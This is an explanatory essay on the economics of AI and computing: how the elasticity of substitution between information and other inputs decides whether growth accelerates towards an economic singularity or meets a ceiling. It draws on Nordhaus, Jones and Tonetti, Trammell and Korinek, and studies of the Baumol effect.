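# Can information technology alone keep productivity growth accelerating? Substitution between information and other inputs

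## The question and the economic ideas it rests on

Computing has become cheaper faster, and for longer, than almost anything else that firms use in production. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Artificial intelligence (AI) is getting cheaper even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises work at the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test questions or puzzles, falls about 13-fold a year. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from this stability.

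Whether the fast-growing part of the economy can eventually make the whole economy accelerate depends on how easily information can replace other things. As Nordhaus puts it, the economy "does not run on bits alone". People cannot eat the output of a phone, and every good takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. If information easily replaces these, either in what firms use or in what consumers buy, growth rises. Growth can rise without bound only if replacement is easy in production, because that is the only place where cheap information helps produce more information. If replacement is hard in both production and consumption, further progress in information technology will eventually matter little to the economy. The paper that makes this argument has three versions: Nordhaus (2015), a working paper; the 2017 revision; and Nordhaus (2021), the article in the *American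 Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

### How far the price of information has fallen

To compare clerks with microprocessors, Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, used as his unit a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated 253 devices by how many times each could complete a standard bundle of computations in a given time. The bundle had to change from plain addition for the early machines to suites of complex tasks for the late ones, so the long comparison is rough. He estimates that performance improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard.

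Nearly all of that came after the Second World War. Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, boasted in 1909 that its product let a clerk list and add figures six times as fast as by hand. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power rose perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and grew 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

The 53 percent figure should be read as yearly growth in computing per dollar, which means the cost of a computation fell about 35 percent a year. The 2017 paper and the published article both describe it as a yearly decline in that cost, which cannot be literally right. A cost that fell 53 percent a year for 74 years would end up about 10^24 times smaller, but the paper's chart spans only 16 powers of ten. Growth of 53 percent a year in computing per dollar fits the chart and agrees with the earlier study's 55 percent.

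AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which reviewed Nordhaus's data among others, found a similar long-run pace, with instructions per second per dollar growing tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. It also found that growth had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years in the six to eight years before 2015. Nordhaus also saw that chips were improving more slowly, but thought that parallel and cloud computing and better software had made up for it in many applications.

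The price of computing is for a fixed amount of arithmetic, whereas the price of AI is for a fixed benchmark score, which a better-designed model can reach with less arithmetic. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent per question. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Roodman and Bye find that prices fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to the 13-fold yearly figure. They find this six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. This is consistent with the corrected reading of Nordhaus, in which computing per dollar grows 53 percent a year and so takes six years to grow 13-fold.

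The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because sellers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists some that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at certain performance levels. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact, since a benchmark is an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

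Some prices in the industry are going up. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its hourly charge for one popular AI chip, the H100, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026. So a given level of AI performance is getting cheaper while the machines that deliver it get more expensive. Both trends matter to the question because the machines take materials, power and factories to build.

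### Inputs, shares and productivity

A production function is a formula that calculates how much an economy or firm produces from the amounts of the inputs it uses. A bakery's inputs include flour, ovens, electricity and bakers' hours. For this question, two groups of inputs are enough. Information capital means the computers, communications equipment, software and AI systems used in production. Other inputs means everything else, including labour, land, energy, materials and ordinary machines.

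An input's factor share is the fraction of total income it earns. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, so an input with a 5 percent share raises output by about 0.05 percent when its quantity grows by 1 percent. If information capital has a 5 percent share and grows by 20 percent in a year, it adds about one percentage point to output growth. Jones observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This weighting by factor share explains much of the difference.

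Productivity has two common measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in the measured inputs does not explain. If output rises 3 percent in a year while labour, which earns 65 percent of income, grows 1 percent and capital, which earns the other 35 percent, grows 2 percent, the inputs account for 1.35 percentage points of output growth and TFP for the other 1.65. Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, was referring to measures like these when he remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

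### The elasticity of substitution

Shares change, and how they change depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ, or sigma). This is the percentage change in the ratio in which two inputs or goods are used when their relative price changes by one percent.

If margarine becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to butter, many households switch, and the ratio of margarine to butter they buy might rise by 30 percent, which would be a σ of about 3. Spending on margarine rises relative to spending on butter, even though each tub costs less. For cars and tyres, σ is close to zero. A car needs four tyres whatever they cost, so when tyres get 10 percent cheaper, drivers buy hardly any more of them per car, and tyres make up a smaller share of the cost of driving.

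When the elasticity of substitution between two items is above 1, the item that becomes cheaper gains share, and economists call the two substitutes. When it is below 1, the item that becomes cheaper loses share, and they call the two complements. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses the stricter terms "gross substitutes" and "gross complements". Complements in this sense can still replace each other a little, but not enough to offset the fall in price.

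The usual way to put σ into a production function is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, which Kenneth Arrow and colleagues introduced in 1961. With information I and other inputs X, output Y is

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of information. I measures effective quantity, so a computer that does twice the work counts as two computers. The formula is undefined when σ equals 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = I^a·X^(1−a).

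The rule for shares takes two steps. One more unit of information adds a·I^(ρ−1)·Y^(1−ρ) to output, and under competition that is what each unit earns, so information as a whole earns a·I^ρ·Y^(1−ρ). By the same reasoning other inputs earn (1 − a)·X^ρ·Y^(1−ρ). Divide the first by the second and Y drops out:

share of information / share of other inputs = [a/(1 − a)]·(I/X)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose information starts with 5 percent of income and its quantity grows tenfold while the other inputs stay fixed. The ratio of information's share to the share of the other inputs starts at 5/95. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, the ratio grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.58, and information's share rises to about 7.7 percent. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio shrinks to a tenth of its starting value, and information's share falls to about 0.5 percent.

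An input can grow tenfold and lose nine tenths of its share if its price falls far enough. With σ at 0.5, users have so little use for the extra information that its price relative to other inputs has to drop to a hundredth of its old level before they will take it all. Ten times the quantity at a hundredth of the price makes the bill one tenth as large. With σ at 1.25, the relative price drops only to about 16 percent of its old level, so the bill goes up.

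| Growth in information, other inputs fixed | Share if σ = 1.25 | Share if σ = 1 | Share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tenfold | 7.7% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Thousandfold | 17% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Millionfold | 45% | 5% | 0.000005% |

The first column of shares shows that information can be slow to take over income even when σ is above 1. Information has to grow a millionfold for its share to get near half, which takes more than 30 years at 53 percent a year. The tenfold increase in information raises output by only 15.5 percent if σ is 1.25 and 4.7 percent if σ is 0.5. Both values of σ are illustrative, and the real value is disputed.

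### Three things that "faster growth" can mean

A forecast that AI will speed up growth may mean any of three outcomes, which differ greatly over time. An economy of size 100 that grows 2 percent a year reaches 269 after 50 years.

A one-off rise in output makes an economy larger but doesn't change its growth rate afterward. An economy that starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year reaches 269 after 50 years. If a new technology makes it 20 percent larger than it would have been, it reaches 323. If the growth rate is permanently higher, say 3 percent, it reaches 438. If the growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, the economy reaches about 2,760 and is growing by nearly 12 percent a year by the end of the period.

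These cases are hard to tell apart early on. If the 20 percent gain arrives over ten years, growth runs at almost 4 percent for that decade and then falls back to 2. Midway through the decade, an observer with only the growth figures could mistake this case for either of the others.

Trammell and Korinek use a simple case to show how the second outcome can turn into the third. In it, machines can do all work, including building more machines. If each machine builds the same number of new ones every year, the stock of machines grows at a constant rate, and eventually output does too. If the machines also get better at building, the stock might double in one year and triple in the next, so growth does not settle at a steady rate.

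An economic singularity is this third outcome, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Nordhaus dates its arrival to when growth passes 20 percent a year. Output in his model is finite on every date, so the term does not imply infinite output. A finite-time explosion is a stronger case, in which a model's output reaches infinity at a definite date.

### Good, Simon and the origins of the idea

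The word "singularity" in this sense goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Most people now associate it with a mechanism that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and those would design even better ones. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good considered only intelligence and left out prices and scarce materials, and Nordhaus complains that the later discussion among computer scientists has no explicit economics either.

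Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, published *The Shape of Automation* in the same year. He believed that computers would become able, within his own time, to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising much as before, without any great acceleration. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) predicted an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, a doubling in twenty years or about 3.5 percent growth a year. He also thought scarcity was a far more serious problem than too much abundance.

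Simon argued that, at existing wages and interest rates, an invention that reduces the labour or capital needed per unit of output brings the cost of production below the selling price. Competition then pushes up wages, interest rates or both until the gap closes, so automation cannot lower both at once. Simon added that savers will supply capital at a roughly constant interest rate, so nearly all of the gain goes to wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) notes that economists later derived much the same result without knowing it was in his book. The result is that new technology need not lower every worker's wage, and should raise the average wage if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods.

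Nordhaus accepts the result about wages and interest but thinks Simon's two forecasts conflict, since computers able to do everything people do would probably make productivity accelerate greatly. He attributes the conflict to a further assumption, that capital's share of income would stay about constant. Under the share rule, if improving machines drive growth and effective capital therefore outpaces labour year after year, a constant share requires σ to be exactly 1.

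## How substitution in production decides between acceleration and a limit

Simon assumed that capital's share of income was constant. Nordhaus builds a growth model in which this share can change. In that model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether better computing leads to ever faster growth or to a limit.

### The model and its three cases

The model economy makes a single good, which people can consume or turn into information capital. Output, Y, depends on two inputs, and doubling both doubles output. One input is effective information capital, A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A is their productivity. The other is labour, L, which Nordhaus uses to stand for all other inputs, including land, energy and ordinary machines. Labour grows at a constant rate n. Machine productivity grows at a constant rate h, for reasons outside the model, and nothing else improves.

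People save a constant fraction v of output and invest it. Leaving aside wear and tear, the stock of machines grows at the rate v·Y/K. Effective capital grows faster, at h + v·Y/K, because the machines also get better. If s is information capital's share of income, weighting each input's growth by its share gives the growth rate of output:

g = s·(h + v·Y/K) + (1 − s)·n

Suppose s is one third, h is 10 percent, the stock of machines grows 5 percent a year and labour is constant. Effective capital then grows 15 percent a year, and output grows a third as fast, at 5 percent. Machines and output grow at the same pace, so this could continue forever if s stayed at one third. But effective capital is growing faster than labour, so by the share rule s stays constant only if σ is exactly 1.

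If σ is 1, growth settles at a constant rate, n + h·s/(1 − s), which depends heavily on s, information capital's share of income. With h at 10 percent and constant labour, growth is about 0.5 percent a year when s is 5 percent, and 10 percent a year when s is 50 percent.

If σ is below 1, information capital becomes so abundant that its share falls towards zero. Output growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, so output per worker stops growing. This result assumes that only information capital improves. Trammell and Korinek note that technology has made labour in developed countries about 2 percent more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution. If that continued, output per worker would still grow about 2 percent a year, but progress in computing would stop adding to that growth.

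If σ is above 1, information capital's share rises towards 1. Labour hardly matters to output any more, and Y approaches c·A·K, where c is a constant. The growth rate then approaches

g = h + v·c·A

Since A grows at the rate h, the second term does too. With h at 10 percent, it doubles about every seven years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that, oddly, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from investment. Each machine produces more every year, so the same saving rate pays for more new machines per existing machine, and those machines are better too.

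The growth rate in this model has no upper bound, but it never becomes infinite. Once it is far above h, it doubles about every seven years. In a finite-time explosion, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and starts at 2 percent a year, the economy doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, and again after another 6.25. All the later doublings happen before year 50, when output becomes infinite. Nordhaus's model lacks the feedback needed for such an explosion, because a larger economy does not make A grow faster.

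Trammell and Korinek find that dropping the assumption of a constant saving rate would not normally prevent the acceleration, even though people might save less as they grow rich. When machines can replace labour, the return on capital rises with machine productivity, which gives people more reason to postpone consumption. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people's willingness to postpone consumption declined quickly enough as they grew richer.

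### The simulation, and why the wait can be long

To see how fast this could happen, Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, h at 10 percent and σ at 1.25. In the 2017 revision, growth takes off after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the same time as capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

Wages also soar, rising 200 percent a year by year 80. In a CES economy where labour is constant and only capital improves, wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by σ. With σ at 1.25, they grow four fifths as fast as output, so workers get rich while their share of income falls toward zero. The larger σ is, the more slowly wages grow relative to output, and if machines and workers are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite), wages do not grow at all. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the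 same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up, but immigrants with different skills raise the total that existing workers earn.

Some workers can lose heavily even if the average worker does not. In one variant of the model, Nordhaus splits labour into unskilled workers, whom information capital can replace perfectly, and skilled workers, whom it can replace only imperfectly. The unskilled wage falls in proportion to the price of capital, while the skilled wage rises steeply. As a precedent, he cites the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and whose skill was in great demand until adding machines arrived. Computers could instead replace professionals such as doctors and teachers, who would then move into unskilled work. Nordhaus expects that pay would be much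 more equal in that case.

John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that capital would become so plentiful that its owners could no longer live off its scarcity. Nordhaus identifies this as the case where σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, labour's share vanishes instead, and what happens to most people depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

The 70 years depend heavily on σ. Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio of its share to labour's is 0.5. For capital to reach 80 percent of income, the ratio has to double three times, to 4. By the share rule, each doubling of the ratio takes σ/(σ − 1) doublings of effective capital relative to labour, a number that becomes very large as σ approaches 1.

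| σ | Doublings of effective capital needed | Years if effective capital grows 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 45 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 74 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 164 |
| 1.05 | 63 | 312 |

The true waits would be somewhat shorter, because investment speeds up as capital's share rises. But an economy with σ = 1.05 would look almost exactly like one with σ = 1 for its first century, so a century of steady growth would not rule out an eventual acceleration.

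The number of doublings also depends on the starting share. Nordhaus's model groups ordinary machines with labour, so its capital should strictly be information capital alone, which earns far less than a third of income. If that share starts at 5 percent and σ is 1.25, it takes 31 doublings to reach 80 percent, about twice as many as in the table. Faster progress would make up for some of this. Nordhaus sets h at 10 percent, but computing per dollar has grown by 53 percent a year.

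### How high the ceiling is when σ is below 1

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for how much richer unlimited information could make the economy when σ is below 1. In their model, output comes from many tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, but the algebra is the same as with two inputs.

In the CES formula, ρ is negative when σ is below 1. As the quantity of information I grows without limit, I^ρ goes to zero and output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·X. So output has a ceiling set by the other inputs, X. To compare the ceiling with today's output, let s be the share of income that information earns today. The other inputs earn 1 − s, which by the share rule equals (1 − a)·(X/Y)^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the ceiling divided by today's output, and since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ),

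highest possible output / output today = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The formula uses only the share s and the elasticity of substitution σ, so there is no need to forecast how good computers will get. For a small share, the gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ), which is about equal to the share itself when σ is one half.

Jones and Tonetti first apply it to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI did all software tasks with infinite productivity, and σ were 0.5, GDP would rise by 2 percent. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assume cognitive work earns half of that, so s is one third and 1/(1 − s) is 1.5. At their preferred σ of 0.3, the exponent is 0.3/0.7 and output rises by a factor of 1.19 (they print 1.18). At σ of 0.5 the factor is 1.5, and at 0.75 it is 3.38.

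| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times today's output |
| 0.9 | +20% | 38 times |
| 0.95 | +47% | about 2,200 times |

An economy growing 2 percent a year gains 19 percent in about nine years and 50 percent in about twenty. So at the lower values of σ, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by as much as a decade or two of ordinary growth. At 0.95, output still has a ceiling, but it is too high to matter for a very long time. Whether σ is just below or just above 1 therefore matters much less than the three cases suggest, because either way better information keeps raising output for a long period.

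When σ is well below 1, most of the gain comes early. With σ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 43 percent, out of a possible 50. Even an infinite increase would add only seven more points, so further progress in AI would add little to output in an economy close to its ceiling.

These numbers are lower than they would be in practice because they assume that nothing else changes. In the example, cognitive work, ordinary capital and physical labour each earn a third of income. A richer economy would invest more. If ordinary capital grew in line with output and σ were 0.5, GDP would double instead of rising by half. The formula also assumes that displaced cognitive workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the physical workforce would double, and with the extra capital GDP would quadruple. With σ at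 0.3, the same two changes would raise the GDP multiple from 1.19 to about 2.7. GDP would still have a ceiling, but quadrupling is as much growth as 70 years at 2 percent would produce.

Workers cannot switch jobs so easily. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes both effects but makes them gradual. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. The supply of capital grows only as its return rises. The paper sets σ at 0.5 across tasks. In its extreme scenario, whose likelihood the paper does not estimate, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing 15 percent a year. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages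 in other jobs are 34 percent higher.

So growth can be very fast for a few years even when σ is well below 1. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, so their model does not show how long the fast growth would last.

The ceiling also depends on some necessary input staying scarce. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, arguing that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits production. The algebra supports this if investment can supply every input, because doubling the capital stock would then double all the inputs and therefore output, whatever σ was. The objection fails if even one necessary input stays fixed, and Bayesian Investor expects some limits, such as energy, to remain after robots have replaced most labour.

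### Which assumptions give which kind of growth

Nordhaus's model has one good, two inputs and steadily improving machines. Trammell and Korinek's survey covers many models that change one or more of these features. The 2023 version of the survey and the 2025 revision classify the outcomes slightly differently, but the main cases for production are the same in both.

| Assumptions about production | Growth of output | Labour's share of income | Wages |
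|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1, machines improve | No lasting change | Rises to 100% | One-off rise |
| σ above 1, machines do not improve | Permanently higher | Falls to zero | Grow faster |
| σ above 1 but finite, machines improve | Growth rate rises without limit | Falls to zero | Growth rate rises without limit |
| Machines and labour are perfect substitutes, machines improve | Growth rate rises without limit | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
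| Machines can make machines without labour and improve, but σ is 1 in consumer goods | Growth rate rises without limit | Stays constant | Growth rate rises without limit |
| σ above 1 between machines and labour, σ of 1 between these and land, machines improve | Permanently higher | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Machines and labour are perfect substitutes, σ below 1 between these and land | No lasting change | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

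The table shows that a high σ is not enough for an economic singularity. If σ is above 1 but machines never improve, growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. According to Trammell and Korinek, capital can drive growth at a rate equal to the saving rate times a machine's yearly output as a share of its value, and improvements in labour can drive it at their own rate. The economy grows at the slower of these two rates when σ is below 1 and at the faster when σ is above 1. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, a machine produces 40 percent of its own value in a year, and labour improves by 2 percent a year. If σ then rises permanently above 1, growth increases from 2 percent to 8 percent, again ignoring wear and tear.

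The outcome also depends on which goods machines can make without people. Nordhaus's model has only one good, so the same process makes machines and consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek discuss a case in which machines can build more machines without labour, but consumer goods still need people. If σ in the production of consumer goods is exactly 1, the growing stock of machines keeps raising consumption, and labour keeps a constant share of income. If σ is below 1, the need for labour limits consumption however many machines the economy builds. Trammell and Korinek set aside the constant-share case because it relies on σ being exactly 1.

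A fixed input such as land weakens the acceleration even when machines can do all the work. If σ between land and the other inputs is 1, land's share of income is constant. Doubling the machines then slightly less than doubles output, which is enough to stop the growth rate from rising forever. Growth settles at the rate of productivity growth divided by land's share. With a land share of 5 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year gives growth of 20 percent a year, which still reaches Nordhaus's threshold. In an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour is constant, the same productivity growth gives only 1.5 percent. If σ between land and the other inputs is below 1, nearly all income eventually goes to land and growth from machines ends.

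All these models take technical progress as given. The finite-time explosions in the survey come from models in which AI also automates research, so a larger capital stock makes technology improve faster.

σ could change without any breakthrough in AI, although the classification treats it as a permanent feature of the economy. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that could build robots able to do all work but at first doesn't, because robots cost more than people. Ordinary technical progress raises wages, while the cost of a robot stays the same. If a robot that can replace one worker costs $200,000 a year to own and run, the worker earns $60,000, and wages grow 2 percent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 61 years. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes. Economists measuring σ before that date would find no sign of the coming change. The argument requires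 a machine that can do every necessary job at some finite price. If even one necessary job remains that no machine can do, the economy is back to the case with a ceiling.

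## What consumers buy when information becomes cheap

Nordhaus's growth model has a single good, so consumers don't choose between goods. In a real economy, average growth also depends on what people buy. It rises if they spend a growing share of their income on the goods whose productivity grows fastest, and falls if that share shrinks.

The economist William Baumol described the drift towards goods whose productivity grows slowly in the 1960s, starting with the performing arts. A live concert needs about as many musicians as it ever did, while watchmakers now produce far more watches per hour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to watches. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to an activity whose productivity hardly improves. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease. Nordhaus calls the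 opposite drift, towards fast-improving goods, "growth euphoria".

### Information and handicrafts

Nordhaus reduces the problem to two goods, information and handicrafts. Producers make both from the same input, which can be thought of as labour. Productivity grows at a high rate h₁ in information and at a low rate h₂ in handicrafts. Under competition, the price of each good falls relative to wages as fast as its productivity rises, so information gets cheaper relative to handicrafts at the rate h₁ − h₂.

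By the definition of σ, consumers respond by raising the ratio of information to handicrafts they buy at the rate σ·(h₁ − h₂). Spending is price times quantity. The quantity ratio rises at σ·(h₁ − h₂) and the price ratio falls at h₁ − h₂, so

growth rate of (spending on information / spending on handicrafts) = (σ − 1)·(h₁ − h₂)

If ω is information's share of spending, and the amount of labour is constant, total consumption grows at

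g = ω·h₁ + (1 − ω)·h₂

When σ is above 1, ω rises towards 1 and growth approaches h₁. When σ is below 1, ω falls towards zero and growth approaches h₂. In that case, people still buy more information every year, but most workers end up making handicrafts. When σ is exactly 1, the shares and the growth rate stay constant.

Baumol wrote in 1967 that if productivity did not grow in one of an economy's two sectors and the labour force stayed constant, trying to keep the sectors' outputs in balance would push the economy's growth rate towards zero. He later told Nordhaus that he had meant to describe a disease of costs, not to predict slower growth.

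Nordhaus illustrates the favourable case with computers. They made up about 2.0 percent of US consumer spending in 2000, and over the following decade their price fell about 10 percent a year relative to other consumption. With σ at 1.25, their share grows by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percent a year and reaches about 2.6 percent after ten years, almost exactly the actual share. In Nordhaus's calculation, the larger share raises total consumption growth from 1.20 to 1.26 percent a year. Those figures are consistent with productivity growth of 11 percent a year in computers and 1 percent in everything else. The table extends the calculation to longer periods and adds a case with σ below 1.

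| Years | Computers' share, σ = 1.25 | Growth of consumption | Computers' share, σ = 0.75 | Growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.20% | 2.0% | 1.20% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.26% | 1.6% | 1.16% |
| 50 | 6.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.06% |
| 100 | 20% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 1.02% |
| 200 | 75% | 8.5% | 0.01% | 1.00% |

Even with σ above 1, computers would take a century to reach a fifth of spending, partly because they start from such a small share. Households bought only 23 percent of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, and businesses bought the rest.

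### Why the favourable case has a ceiling

Growth in this model is a weighted average of two given rates, so it cannot exceed the larger one. In the table, growth can approach 11 percent a year but never pass it. Growth could keep rising without limit only if h₁ itself kept rising, and consumers' choices do not raise h₁.

Consumer demand lacks the feedback that drives acceleration in the production model, because people use up the information they buy, and the supply of labour does not depend on how much information they consume. Growth would still pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent a year if all consumption improved as fast as computing per dollar has. But it would then level off, so consumer demand alone cannot produce an economic singularity.

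### The evidence from American spending

To see how spending shifts when relative prices change, Nordhaus used official US data, beginning in 1929, on 89 categories of consumption, from owner-occupied housing to food eaten on the farms that grow it. For several periods, he regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that categories whose relative prices rose tended to gain share, as happens when σ is below 1. One minus the coefficient gives a rough estimate of σ.

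| Period | Coefficient | Implied σ | Statistically distinguishable from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–1948 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| 1948–1969 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1969–1990 | 0.06 | 0.94 | No |
| 1990–2013 | −0.17 | 1.17 | No |
| 1929–2012 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Yes, narrowly |
| All four subperiods pooled | 0.19 | 0.81 | Yes, narrowly |

Nordhaus reads the long-run and pooled results as a clear sign that σ is below 1. That conclusion depends heavily on data from the two decades after the Second World War. σ cannot be distinguished from 1 in the data since 1969, and the latest estimate is slightly above 1. The 2021 article probably adds no later years to these regressions, since their data file in Nordhaus's published data and code (2021) dates from June 2014.

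The regressions also assume that prices move because technology changed, not because demand did. If growing demand from an ageing population pushes up both the price and the share of health care, the regression will tend to underestimate σ.

Shifts in spending have had only a small effect on growth. Nordhaus estimates that they have reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The spending shares of fast- and slow-improving categories had barely changed over the previous two decades, so the Baumol effect was weak.

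A single good with a fast-falling price and a high σ would eventually take over spending, and an average over 89 categories could miss it. Nordhaus therefore looked separately at six information sectors. As a group they became cheaper and gained share in every subperiod, but the individual sectors differ widely. From 1990 to 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell 21.1 percent a year and its share rose 4.7 percent a year, which implies a σ of about 1.2. Video equipment became 11.1 percent cheaper a year but lost share. Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of σ above 1 across the six sectors, though six are too few to establish whether one exists.

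*Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2008), an earlier study of 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001, found a larger drag. Among industries with well-measured output, one extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with prices falling about one point a year faster and output growing about three quarters of a point faster. Since output rose less than prices fell, the fast-improving industries tended to lose share, though this loss was only marginally statistically significant. The implied price elasticity of demand, which corresponds to σ when there are many goods, is about 0.7 in absolute value.

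To measure the effect on growth, Nordhaus kept each industry's actual productivity growth and changed only the industry shares. TFP would have grown 1.49 percent a year over the whole period with the 1948 shares, but only 0.85 percent with the 2001 shares. Other periods and productivity measures gave gaps between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points, and he settled on slightly more than half a point. This estimate compares the economy's composition at the two ends of the period. If the shares moved steadily between them, the average drag over the half-century was about half as large.

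Industry data are an imperfect guide to what consumers want. Within manufacturing, hours worked grew faster in industries with faster productivity growth, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. Nordhaus thinks foreign trade explains this, since a manufacturer that cuts its price can take customers from producers abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Statisticians also estimate the output of health care and education largely from their inputs, so measured productivity in these services can hardly rise, and their drag on overall productivity growth may be overstated.

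### Europe, and forecasts for AI

Recent European studies reach different conclusions about whether the drag exists. *Productivity growth in Europe* (Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, 2026) repeated Nordhaus's industry tests on 16 European countries and 16 sectors, with data from 1995 to 2020. Prices again rose faster in sectors with slow productivity growth, though the link was much weaker than in the American study. But the productive sectors gained share of total output instead of losing it. If the sectors' shares had stayed at their 1995 levels, aggregate productivity would have grown at almost the same rate as it actually did.

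The result for fixed shares is more convincing than the regressions. The regressions use yearly changes, and in a boom an industry's sales and its measured productivity tend to rise together, whatever σ is. Nordhaus used periods of a decade or more to avoid this business-cycle effect. Hennessy and colleagues point out that sector shares moved much less in their sample than in the longer American sample, so a Baumol effect had less chance to appear.

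Over a longer period, the Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth* (2026) does find a drag. Its model of eight linked sectors compares the economic structure of the four largest euro-area countries in 1970 and 2020. An improvement in manufacturing now raises the whole economy's labour productivity less than it did in 1970, while an improvement in services such as information, communication and professional work raises it more. But from 1999 to 2019 the TFP of these services fell on average in Germany, Italy and Spain. In the United States it grew faster than in any of the four, mainly because of information and communication. Spending more on services therefore need not slow growth if those services improve.

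AI could bring back the Baumol effect because it helps some industries much more than others. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 US industries, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. Together, these gains could contribute up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect reduces this contribution only slightly if σ between the industries' products is high enough, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

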